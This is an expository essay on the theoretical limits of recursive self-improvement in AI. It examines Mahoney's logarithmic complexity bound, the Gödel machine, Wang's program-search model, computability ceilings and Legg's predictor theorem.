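# Information-theoretic limits on recursive self-improvement in AI

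## What does it mean to call self-improvement possible but impractical?

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system produces a better successor, which in turn produces a better one, and so on. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a program that rewrites its own code or trains its own replacement. Some theorists hold that this process is logically possible but would run too slowly to matter. They argue that a program cut off from the world has only the information its makers gave it, and that rewriting this information adds almost nothing. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, reports the view that RSI remains theoretically possible but that a proof about program complexity implies "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" in practice.

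The idea being criticized goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In an earlier sketch (Good, 1962), the builders educate the machine and teach it its own construction before asking it for a larger and more economical design, so Good did not assume that the machine was isolated from the world.

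For decades the main objection to recursive self-improvement was based on experience. Researchers kept building programs meant to learn and extend themselves, but the programs kept stalling, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest. Sceptics generalised from these failures and called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", though repeated failures cannot show whether it is impossible or merely hard. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviewed that record and leaned slightly towards thinking it possible, because the scientific community as a whole keeps learning with no visible ceiling and a machine might emulate it.

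Matt Mahoney, a programmer who worked on data compression, raised a different kind of doubt in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked for a toy example, a simulated environment in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and a fitness function "not of the agent's choosing" determines which survive. He also ruled out any simulation that gives the agents outside advice.

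His message listed the arguments he knew on each side. In favour of RSI:

- People improve themselves through schooling, practice and reading, though he granted that this was arguably not RSI.
- Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would bring computers level with the brain within a few decades, or sooner with better algorithms.
- Raising machine intelligence should be a straightforward hardware upgrade.
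- Evolution used only about 10^7 bits of genetic information to build brains that can learn 10^9 bits, so human beings should be able to understand their own code.

Against it:

- A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
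- He knew of no model of RSI, in humans, animals, machines or software, that did not rely on evolution.

The objections differ in strength. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the one about an agent already being as smart as its product in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), writing that on that reasoning "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The difficulty of testing is more serious, but it concerns evaluation and would arise with any amount of information. Only the objection about Turing machines is mathematical, and the claim that RSI is possible but impractical grew out of it. In September Mahoney announced that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper defining RSI. The paper's proof about complexity is the one Yampolskiy cites.

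### Bits, complexity and closed systems

A *bit* is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as how a fair coin landed. Learning which of eight equally likely boxes holds a prize gives three bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining boxes are enough to find it.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits of information that one observation of a source yields. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has zero.

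*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose a friend looks at a hidden fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin, because the errors leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of the original one bit. If a second person passes the report on and independently gets it wrong one time in ten, their version carries only about 0.32 bits about the coin.

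The loss illustrates a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Processing can lose information about the outside world but cannot create it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) stresses this point in its discussion of self-improvement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the example that someone who has not seen how a coin landed cannot build a more intelligent successor that knows. The commenter fully accepts this limit but denies that believers in recursive self-improvement ever thought otherwise.

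*Algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, applies to a single object instead of a source. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object, regardless of running time. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, since a one-line program prints it and the number one million takes only 20 bits to write. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one such record in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The entropy of a million fair flips is also a million bits, so the two measures agree here. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a notebook on the subject, describes the same match for independent, identically distributed events in general.

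K measures the length of the shortest program that produces an object, not how intricate the object looks, so the word "complexity" is misleading here. Yudkowsky's example is the Mandelbrot set, a fractal with a tiny K because one very simple equation generates all its endless swirls. A single swirl can have a higher K than the whole set, because the program must also specify where to look. Random noise has the highest K. No program can compute K exactly for every object, so K is more useful for proofs than for measurement.

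A *closed system* receives no information from outside after it starts, and it uses only tests that its designers built in at the start. A program that plays chess against itself on a sealed computer is closed. Connecting it to a thermometer would open it, and so would connecting it to a source of true randomness, because every random bit is new information. Yudkowsky makes an exception for such sources when he writes that no closed system can increase its K. An autonomous system need not be closed. The automated scientist that Zenil and colleagues describe would be highly autonomous, working with little human help, but it would not be closed, because it reads instruments, queries databases and runs experiments.

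An *evaluator* determines whether a change counts as better. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, a game's rules, a trained judge or a person. An *independent evaluator* is one whose verdicts do not derive from the current model's own outputs. Zenil and colleagues point out that without one, a rising score may mean only that the model has become more self-consistent.

A closed system can still have an independent evaluator. Mahoney later explained that by agents figuring things out for themselves he meant that the parent has "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He then described a scheme in which an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself and the two play chess, having agreed that the loser dies. The rules of chess are part of the system from the start, and they determine the winner independently of either player's judgment. If a deterministic pseudorandom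 generator produces the alterations, the system is closed. Mahoney recognized that improvement would stop once the agents had completely solved chess. The chess players are not "epistemically closed", a phrase Zenil and colleagues reserve for a worse kind of isolation, in which a model's training targets, tests and evidence all come from the same family of models.

### The argument in four premises

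With these terms in hand, the case for "possible but impractical" runs as follows.

1. RSI proper uses no information from outside the system.
2. A closed system's algorithmic complexity grows at most logarithmically with the number of rewrites.
3. Capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks within given limits of time and computing power, requires algorithmic complexity.
4. Processes that take in outside information, such as biological evolution, gain far more bits per step.

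Therefore RSI is possible, but too slow to matter.

Only premise 2 is a theorem, and it is a corrected version of what Mahoney wrote in June. He stated that no machine can output a more complex one, which is false. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, found a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes and accepts in *Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc's machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so at some point a machine must build a successor more complex than itself. However, only the model number changes, and its length grows logarithmically, to about 20 bits after a million copies and 30 after a billion. McCabe gives the general theorem that explains this limit, which is that the complexity of a program's output is at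 most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant.

Yudkowsky illustrates this limit with a program that simulates 10^44 competing organisms, roughly one estimate of all the creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the code that specifies the tournament. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) gives a recent formal version, in which the complexity of a closed architecture's whole history is fixed at the outset. According to the paper, such a system cannot keep making choices that add information not already in its earlier history, but a program of fixed complexity may still generate structure without end.

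Premise 3, that capability requires complexity, connects the argument's claims about bits to its conclusion about ability, but no theorem establishes it in the form the argument needs. Another commenter on the LessWrong post notes a related theorem, that a predictor which eventually succeeds on every sequence up to some high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit on programs that decide whether other programs ever halt, but he calls the step from "more complex" to "able to solve more" a non sequitur. McCabe objects that a billion PCs have a K not much above that of one PC, yet are far more useful. The definition of K ignores running time and the definition of capability includes it, so the two could easily diverge, and it takes argument and evidence to determine how far they do in practice.

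Premise 4 is empirical. Testing it requires estimating how many bits selection (keeping some variants and discarding others) adds to a genome in each generation, and then doing the same for the rival processes. "Per step" also leaves open how to measure time, since a human generation takes decades and a program might rewrite itself in a second. Mahoney's figures suggest how much information an open system can absorb. If a brain can learn 10^9 bits and its genome supplied 10^7, one lifetime of experience can bring in a hundred times as much information as evolution left in the genes, though a remembered bit and a genetic bit may not be equally useful.

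### Which systems count as self-improving

Premise 1 is a definition, so the only question is who accepts it. In a message of 16 September 2008, which Denis (2008) reproduces in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney wrote that "RSI does not make use of external information not available at the start." He excluded machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic development. His possible examples of real self-improvement were books on how to write books, software that helps engineers write software, computer-aided design of faster computers, genetic engineering for larger brains, and accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge.

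The boundary is unclear, partly because several of the accepted examples take in a great deal of outside information. Learning to design a faster chip, for example, requires testing chips. Mahoney's stated reason also has as much to do with goals as with information. The agents who carry out the improvement must know the goal, how to compute it and how to test their progress towards it. Evolution fails this test because it "aims" at competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive, and teaching fails because teacher and student want different things. The information and goal tests can give different results. A genetic algorithm running in a sealed computer uses no outside information, so the logarithmic limit applies to it, yet Mahoney had excluded it in June because the agents did not choose their own fitness function.

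Other writers define RSI differently. For Yampolskiy, it requires a system that "gets better at getting better", and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires growth in the capacity to improve. Neither condition concerns where the information comes from. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Wen adds that repeated optimization is not enough to establish RSI, but includes self-training, the design of AI agents and automated research under the term. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in 2026 and counts its "evolutionary optimization loops" among the foundations, although Mahoney had said that evolution is not RSI. When leading labs call autonomous self-improvement near, as they do in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), they are not promising a system that improves without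 outside information.

Under Mahoney's definition, the logarithmic limit holds, but much of what people now call RSI doesn't qualify. Under the wider usage, those systems count as RSI, but the limit does not apply to any that take in new data, measurements or human judgements as they run. McCabe thought this made the whole issue moot, because the input to any real device is hugely complex anyway. Some present systems may still be closed in the strict sense. For example, a trained language model that revises its own tools on an isolated computer, against a fixed test suite, receives nothing new after it starts. Everything the model learned from human text was "available at the start", so the system is closed even though it begins with an enormous amount of information.

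## In what mathematical sense is recursive self-improvement possible?

Mahoney's draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) in terms of programs and numbers rather than intelligence. Yampolskiy sets out these definitions one by one. RSI is possible under them, because a program of a few lines satisfies them. "Improvement" means a higher score on a fixed goal within the same running time, and "information" means algorithmic complexity. The system is closed, because a program's only input is a number that sets its running time or a signal to output its successor.

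### Mahoney's model

The definitions build on one another.

1. A *goal* is a function G from natural numbers to real numbers. Every output of a program is a string of symbols, and every string has a number that encodes it, so G can give a score to a chess move, a proof or a design.
2. *P(t)* is the number that program P outputs when it receives t as its input and runs for t steps. If P has not halted by then, P(t) is 0.
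3. P *has goal G* at time t if some longer time limit gives a higher score and no longer limit gives a lower one. In symbols, G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for some t′ > t, and G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for all t′ > t.
4. Q *improves on* P if both have goal G, Q scores higher than P under some time limit, and P does not overtake Q under any longer one.
5. An *improving sequence* is an infinite list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program improves on the one before.
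6. P₁ is an *RSI program* if each program in such a sequence outputs the next when it receives the special input −1, so that Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

The last clause of the fourth definition is a correction, because Yampolskiy's text contradicts itself. The text has P and Q share "goal Q", a slip for G, and then requires that G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)) for some t and also for no t. As printed, no program could ever improve on another. His conference paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, has the same misprint. The impossible condition includes a second, later time t′, so Mahoney probably intended it to rule out P beating Q later.

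A "goal" in this sense is only a pattern in a program's scores, and the program does not have to represent it internally. A program that plays checkers perfectly has no goal by this definition, because extra time cannot raise its score. The model also sets no limit on how long a program may take to output its successor. The sequence would still count if P₁ took a second and P₂ took a million years. The model can therefore establish that RSI is possible, but not how fast it would go.

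The simplest example uses the goal G(x) = x, so larger numbers are better. Let Pₙ be a program with the number n stored in its code. Given a time limit t, it prints t + n. Given −1, it prints a copy of itself with n + 1 in place of n. With a limit of 1,000 steps, P₁ prints 1,001, P₂ prints 1,002 and the millionth program prints 1,001,000. Each program's score keeps rising as its time limit grows, so each has the goal G, and each scores one more than its predecessor. When the stored number gains a digit, however, the addition takes slightly longer, so under some very short limit Pₙ may have finished while its successor is still running and scores 0. This is why the fourth definition should only forbid P from overtaking Q later. P₁ is an RSI program with an endless sequence of improvements.

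These improvements have little value. A program that prints t × t beats the millionth member of the sequence under any limit above about 1,000 steps, and it beats every other member too once the limit is long enough. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a more meaningful example, a program that tries to find large prime numbers within t steps. It varies its own source code and tests whether the modified versions find larger primes for various values of t. The rules of arithmetic are an independent evaluator, but a finite number of trials cannot show that a new version remains better under every longer limit.

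All these programs have to output an altered copy of their own code. One objection Yampolskiy collects is that a system cannot contain a full model of itself, because the model would take up all its memory and leave no room to record the result. Any memory added to make room would become part of the system, which would then have to model that memory too, and so on.

Programmers solved the copying part of this problem long ago with the *quine*, a program that prints its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a quine stores a template of its text as data and prints that template with a copy of the template inserted into it. It needs only one stored description, which it uses twice. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same arrangement for a self-reproducing machine, in which one module builds whatever a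 blueprint describes and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

Zhang and colleagues derive self-improving programs from Kleene's second recursion theorem, the theorem behind quines. By this theorem, for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly as its own transformed version does. They choose the transformation "simulate this program for T steps, evaluate the result and modify the code accordingly", so some program does all of this to its own code. They also prove that, within their formal model, a chain of such modifications can reach any source code. The objection about memory therefore fails, but time is still a constraint. A program needs at least about T steps to simulate its own first T steps, so the simulation can't reveal the program's behavior much sooner than running it would.

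### Why complexity grows only logarithmically

The proof of Mahoney's bound is short. To specify the program Pₙ, it is enough to give P₁, the number n and one fixed instruction: feed −1 to the program, take the program that comes out, and repeat until n − 1 rewrites are complete. Anyone with these three items can reconstruct Pₙ exactly. The shortest description of Pₙ can't be longer than this one, so

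K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

The term log₂ n is the length of n in binary. The much smaller term after it is the number of bits needed to mark where the digits of n end, and c is the length of the instruction, which doesn't depend on n. A million rewrites add about 20 bits for the number and about 9 for the marking. A trillion rewrites add about 40 and 11 bits, respectively. Each doubling of the number of rewrites adds roughly one bit.

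The proof assumes that the process is deterministic and takes no input, since otherwise P₁ and n would not determine Pₙ. If each program stored the result of one fair coin flip in its successor, a million rewrites could add a million bits. The proof also ignores running time, as the definition of K allows. The millionth program has a short description, but reconstructing the program from it requires running all the earlier rewrites again.

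Yampolskiy reports the bound as "not greater than O(log n)", a notation that omits constants, including K(P₁), the complexity of the first program. That complexity can be as high as eight billion bits if the program fills a gigabyte. The bound limits only how much complexity rewriting adds to this initial amount. Right after the bound, Yampolskiy mentions that Yudkowsky considered logarithmic returns on "cognitive reinvestment". That is a conjecture about how much ability a system gains by investing in itself, and it does not follow from the theorem about bits.

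The general theorem that McCabe cited against Mahoney's June claim gives a weaker limit, because it allows growth by a small constant at every rewrite. If the constant were 100 bits, the theorem would allow a million rewrites to add 100 million bits. The logarithmic bound is far tighter because every rewrite follows the same instruction, so a description needs to state the instruction only once and give the number of rewrites.

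Complexity growth cannot be zero either, as de Blanc showed with his machine that copies itself and raises its model number. His counting argument extends to every RSI program in Mahoney's sense. Under the repaired definition, no program can appear twice in an improving sequence, because each one eventually does at least as well as all its predecessors and somewhere does better. The sequence therefore contains infinitely many different programs. Fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have a complexity of k bits or less, so for any k, some program in the sequence has a complexity above k bits. Endless self-improvement in this model requires complexity to grow without limit, at a logarithmic pace.

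The guarantee is weak for any realistic number of rewrites. If de Blanc's first machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits, counting alone guarantees only that a more complex descendant appears somewhere among the first 2^1001 machines, a number with 302 digits. In practice the increase comes much sooner, because most model numbers have no description shorter than their own digits. The increase is not steady, however, because some rewrites lower K. For example, the machine numbered exactly one trillion is simpler to specify than most of the machines before it.

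Yudkowsky's claim in *Complexity and Intelligence* that no closed system can gain complexity is therefore true of the system's whole history but not of its state at a given moment. Picking out one program from an improving sequence, like picking out one swirl of the Mandelbrot set, takes extra bits to specify its location. The extra 20 bits in the millionth program give its position in a sequence that P₁ already determined, and they contain no information about the outside world.

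### Mahoney's concession

Two days after Mahoney announced his draft, he conceded that its definition was too broad. Denis, another member of the SL4 list, had objected that self-rewriting programs are an illusion. A universal Turing machine keeps program and data on the same tape, so a program that overwrites part of its own code gains only the use of those cells. He gave the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another. As a recursive program solves the puzzle, its list of pending moves keeps changing, and one could regard that list as a program that rewrites itself. But anyone who sees self-modification there is "watching the wrong program", because the code that produces the list never changes.

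Mahoney agreed, writing that under his definitions "there is no difference between RSI" and a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would score higher if the program ran longer.

In the number-raising example, a single program that never changes its code can do internally everything that the improving sequence does. Given t steps, it spends half of them working through P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, then prints t plus the number of the last one it reached. Its score rises with t, so it has the goal. A program that searches for primes by counting upwards also qualifies.

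The logarithmic bound also holds for any deterministic process without input, including a program that prints the digits of π forever. That program does not improve itself, but after n digits its output has a complexity of at most about log₂ n bits, plus a constant. The bound follows from determinism and isolation and does not depend on self-modification.

Mahoney responded with his definition of RSI as self-improvement without outside information. He then asked how this idea could be "expressed formally as a property of Turing machines", but did not answer the question in that message. The existence proof therefore shows only that some programs make unlimited use of additional time, which is less than its wording suggests and was never in doubt.

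### The Gödel machine

Mahoney's definition does not specify how a program should search for its successor. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a strict rule in 2003 with the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. Part of the initial code is a proof searcher. According to Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, it works systematically through proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. The rest of the code works on the machine's assigned problem. When the searcher proves that a particular rewrite would give higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search, the machine carries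 out the rewrite. The new code may replace the problem solver, the utility function's implementation or the searcher itself.

Schmidhuber calls the design optimal because the machine must prove that rewriting itself now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof covers those alternatives too, and the machine needs no separate procedure for evaluating how it judges rewrites. The design is optimal only relative to its axioms. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite.

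Unlike Mahoney's programs, a Gödel machine need not be closed. It can run as a reinforcement learner, which acts in an environment and receives rewards, and its observations can then add information at any rate the environment allows. If it runs on a sealed computer with a fixed problem, however, it is closed, its proof checker is the independent evaluator, and the logarithmic bound applies.

The difficulty is searching for a useful proof. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force methods based on Levin search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. If a program of l bits would produce a solution in s steps, Levin search finds one within roughly 2^l × s steps. Theorists consider this optimal because 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem, but 2^l can be enormous. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, the length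 of a dozen typed characters, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all. A useful proof about a real program's code would probably be much longer than that, unless the designers supplied a language in which the right proof technique happened to be very short.

A Gödel machine is also limited by its axioms. Schmidhuber acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, that even with unlimited computing power the machine has to ignore improvements that its axioms are too weak to prove. It may therefore never make some good rewrites. Zhang and colleagues report that the builders of practical systems have dropped the proof requirement and rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores. Several of those systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept the name even though they lack the proofs that made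 the original's rewrites reliable.

### Wang's search through a finite set of programs

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, replaced proofs with a score and asked how many steps self-improvement would take. The model has a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs from the set with fixed probabilities. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program and generates the next candidate. Otherwise, the current program generates another candidate. One program in the set is the target, and every other program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target, so a lower score is better.

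Wang works through an example with four programs, where p₁ is the target. For each of the other three, the table shows the time to reach p₁ if that program generates all the candidates itself and the time if better programs may take over.

| Program | What it generates | Expected steps alone | Expected steps with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ | p₁ (75%), p₃ (25%) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | each of the four (25%) | 4 | 2.67 |
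| p₄ | p₂ (58%), itself (42%) | never | 3.06 |

Takeovers cut the time for p₃ by a third, since p₃ often finds p₂ first and p₂ is better at finding p₁. The program p₄ can never generate the target directly, but it can generate a program that does, so it reaches the target in about three steps on average.

Wang then simulated larger sets with random probabilities, from 2 programs up to 2^20 (slightly over a million). The starting program generated all programs with equal probability, and each of the others could generate between 10 and 100 programs. The expected number of steps to the target rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs (R² = 0.983), so doubling the set added a roughly constant number of steps. Blind guessing among a million programs would take a million tries on average, and doubling the set would double that number. All 100 runs on one set of 2^20 programs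 reached the target.

Mahoney's logarithmic bound limits how much complexity self-improvement can add, since n rewrites yield at most about log₂ n additional bits. Wang's logarithmic result is favorable to self-improvement because it describes the length of a search, and finding the best of n programs takes a number of steps proportional to log n. Singling out one program among 2^20 takes 20 bits, so Wang's system gains information about its target at a steady rate, though possibly less than one bit per step. It can do so because the score already contains that information.

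The main restriction, which Wang states openly, is that the score has to exist before the search begins, and computing it takes longer than trying every program to find the best one. If the pseudorandom choices come from a built-in generator, the system is closed and has an independent evaluator, but whoever built the evaluator first had to identify the target. The simulation shows how quickly self-improvement can go when a nearly ideal score is supplied in advance, but not that computing such a score takes less computation than the search it replaces.

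The other restrictions are also considerable. The set of programs is finite, so improvement ends at the best program, unlike in Mahoney's sequences, which never end. Each program's behaviour depends only on which program it is, not on earlier failed attempts. The logarithm describes the number of candidates generated, not how long each program runs. Wang suggests replacing the ideal score with performance on program-design tasks that someone can evaluate, but leaves open what happens when the score is noisy, biased or inconsistent.

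### What rewriting can never reach

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a limit on self-improvement that is not stated in bits. It concerns which problems a program can solve at all, however long it takes. Logicians compare such abilities using *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer every question of one type. For example, an oracle for the halting problem would report whether any given program eventually stops, which no ordinary program can do in every case. C(A) denotes the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve with the help of an oracle A. With no oracle, or with one that a program could replace, C(A) is the class of all computable problems.

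*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) states the theorem that if an agent has access to an oracle A, every decision procedure it can produce by internal self-modification belongs to the class C(A). The agent needs a stronger oracle to get beyond that class.

The reason resembles the proof of the logarithmic bound. If the hundredth version of a program can settle some problem, the first version can too, by producing its successors one after another and then running the hundredth. The original program could therefore already carry out, at least indirectly, any procedure that rewriting can create.

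Computability sets a very high limit on self-improvement. Computable problems include perfect play in chess and Go, finding the best route through any finite list of cities, and searching for a proof of any fixed length. A pocket calculator with unlimited memory and a suitable program could compute anything the largest data centre can, given enough time. Only problems like the general halting problem are uncomputable. Yudkowsky's example in *Complexity and Intelligence* is the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest run of any halting Turing machine with a given number of states. He expects that a self-improving mind without senses could never work out its value for 100 states.

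The theorem leaves open almost everything about self-improvement below its ceiling. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* states that gains can occur within a fixed C(A) and that their rate "requires a resource-bounded analysis", meaning one that counts time and memory. An agent may design its own successors and repeatedly improve how it designs them without leaving the class it started in. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework* likewise describes its limits as a structural upper bound, not as proof that capability cannot grow.

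The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* goes further. It interprets the theorem as ruling out the "qualitative capability jump" assumed in stories about RSI, and concludes that internal revision justifies calling systems "recursively" but not "unboundedly" self-improving. This is correct if a jump means solving uncomputable problems. But the stories usually describe machines that do science and engineering far faster and better than people, and the theorem is not evidence against such machines.

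The ceiling is also no higher for open systems. Connecting a program to cameras and laboratories does not let it solve uncomputable problems unless something in its surroundings acts as an oracle. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems. He notes that a program could not recognise the answers as true unless its designers had built it to trust the light, and that no such light exists in a computable universe. Since the theorem applies equally to open systems, it can't support the claim that isolation makes self-improvement slow.

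### Is a system that can build a smarter one already as smart?

Mahoney objected that an agent able to produce a smarter one would already be that smart, and Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction. Let R₁ be a program that cannot solve problems of difficulty X. Suppose R₁ modifies its source code and can then solve one. The modification could count as part of the solution process, so R₁ was already able to solve the problem. This contradicts the assumption, so R₁ cannot modify itself in any way that would let it solve such problems.

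The proof depends on what "cannot solve" means. If it means "cannot solve in any amount of time, by any method, including building another program", then the conclusion is true and is the same as the computability ceiling. But this definition excludes improvement in the ordinary sense, such as solving a problem faster. A program that would need a billion years to solve a problem can already solve it under this definition, so a successor that needs one second would not count as an improvement.

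The contradiction disappears if "cannot solve" means "cannot solve within a given time and memory". Suppose that R₁ needs 10 hours for each problem of a certain type, but can spend 100 hours writing a program R₂ that needs only one hour per problem. Under a limit of 5 hours per problem, R₁ fails and R₂ succeeds. This is consistent because the limit doesn't include the 100 hours spent writing R₂. Yampolskiy's argument counts that time as part of solving the problem, but R₁ only has to write R₂ once. For a single problem, writing R₂ first takes 101 hours in total instead of 10. From the twelfth problem on, using R₂ takes less total time, even including the time spent writing it.

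A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The source code of AlphaZero after one game is nearly identical to its source code after 10^20 games, apart from about four characters that set the number of games. In a sense, the one-game version can play as well as the 10^20-game version, but it has to play the remaining games first, and until then it is a weaker player.

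Wang's p₄ is an even simpler counterexample. It never generates the target program, but it does generate p₂, which usually generates the target on its first attempt. If we said that p₄ reached the target "by way of" p₂, we could no longer use "reach" to distinguish the abilities of the two programs, which is the purpose of the comparison.

Mahoney made the same claim about testing a smarter agent, and time matters here too. Finding the factors of a large number can be extremely slow, but a weak program can quickly check a proposed pair of primes by multiplying them, even if it could not have found them within the same time limit. This does not apply to abilities that nobody knows how to check.

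Gains in speed from self-improvement can still be small and end early. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes it reaches a fixed point, where further passes change nothing. The program is then better at its task within any given time, which the proof by contradiction would rule out.

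An argument that took resources into account would have to show that finding a better program usually takes more resources than the better program saves. Yampolskiy cites results that lend some support to this. For some hard optimisation problems, a solution to a closely related instance does not make a new instance formally easier, so a system could not rely on past solutions to find later ones faster. Those results concern the worst case and broad classes of difficulty, so a rewrite could make a program a thousand times faster on the problems it is used for without changing its complexity class.

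## Does gaining few bits mean gaining little ability?

The logarithmic bound limits how much algorithmic complexity (K) a closed system can gain by rewriting itself. This limits self-improvement only if capability requires a high K, which was premise 3 of the argument. The best support for that premise is Shane Legg's proof, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

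### What Legg proved

The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A *predictor* is a program that reads the symbols so far and outputs a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if every guess is right from some point on. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. For every n, a predictor that learns all sequences with a K of at most n satisfies

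K(predictor) > n − c,

where c is a fixed number of bits that does not depend on n.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor cannot learn. A second program runs the predictor, adds the opposite of its guess to the sequence and repeats, so every guess is wrong. This program needs only a few more instructions than the predictor, so the sequence's K is at most c bits higher than the predictor's. If the predictor's K were n − c or less, the sequence's K would be at most n, and the predictor would have failed on a sequence it was supposed to learn.

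The limit is close to exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns all these sequences. Nearly all of its bits encode the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. No general method can compute that number, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem, and the bits that encode it are very different from the facts that a camera or a library would supply.

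The theorem also requires success on every sequence up to the limit, which useful predictors rarely need. Suppose a sequence begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. Its K is about a million, but a tiny program that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, however complex the repeated block. A program can therefore predict many sequences far more complex than itself, though never all of them.

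Running time matters even more. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate for all large enough n. For the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10^30 steps, and it doubles with each further symbol. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor. But the short predictor is just as impractical. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first one whose output matches those symbols, which for n = 100 takes more than 10^60 steps.

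Legg points out that the main theorem also holds for complexity measures that count computing time, but premise 3 still does not follow. If a measure combines a program's length with its running time, a predictor can reach the required level of complexity by running longer, with no extra bits. A predictor with little time does need stored knowledge, though it could have computed that knowledge earlier.

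### Must self-improvement proceed by experiment?

Mahoney took Legg's work to mean that an agent cannot predict, and so cannot understand, a system of greater algorithmic complexity. On this reading, a program could never work out in advance how a more complex successor would behave. It would have to make altered copies and test them, and some would do worse. Mahoney concluded that RSI must be experimental and is a kind of evolutionary algorithm, although elsewhere he excluded evolution from RSI.

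Mahoney assumes more than Legg's theorem proves. Legg shows that every predictor fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, but Mahoney needs every predictor to fail on every system more complex than itself. The program that always guesses 0 is a counterexample to Mahoney's premise. A designer also does not have to predict everything a successor will do. It may be enough to prove one property, such as that the successor gives the same answers in fewer steps.

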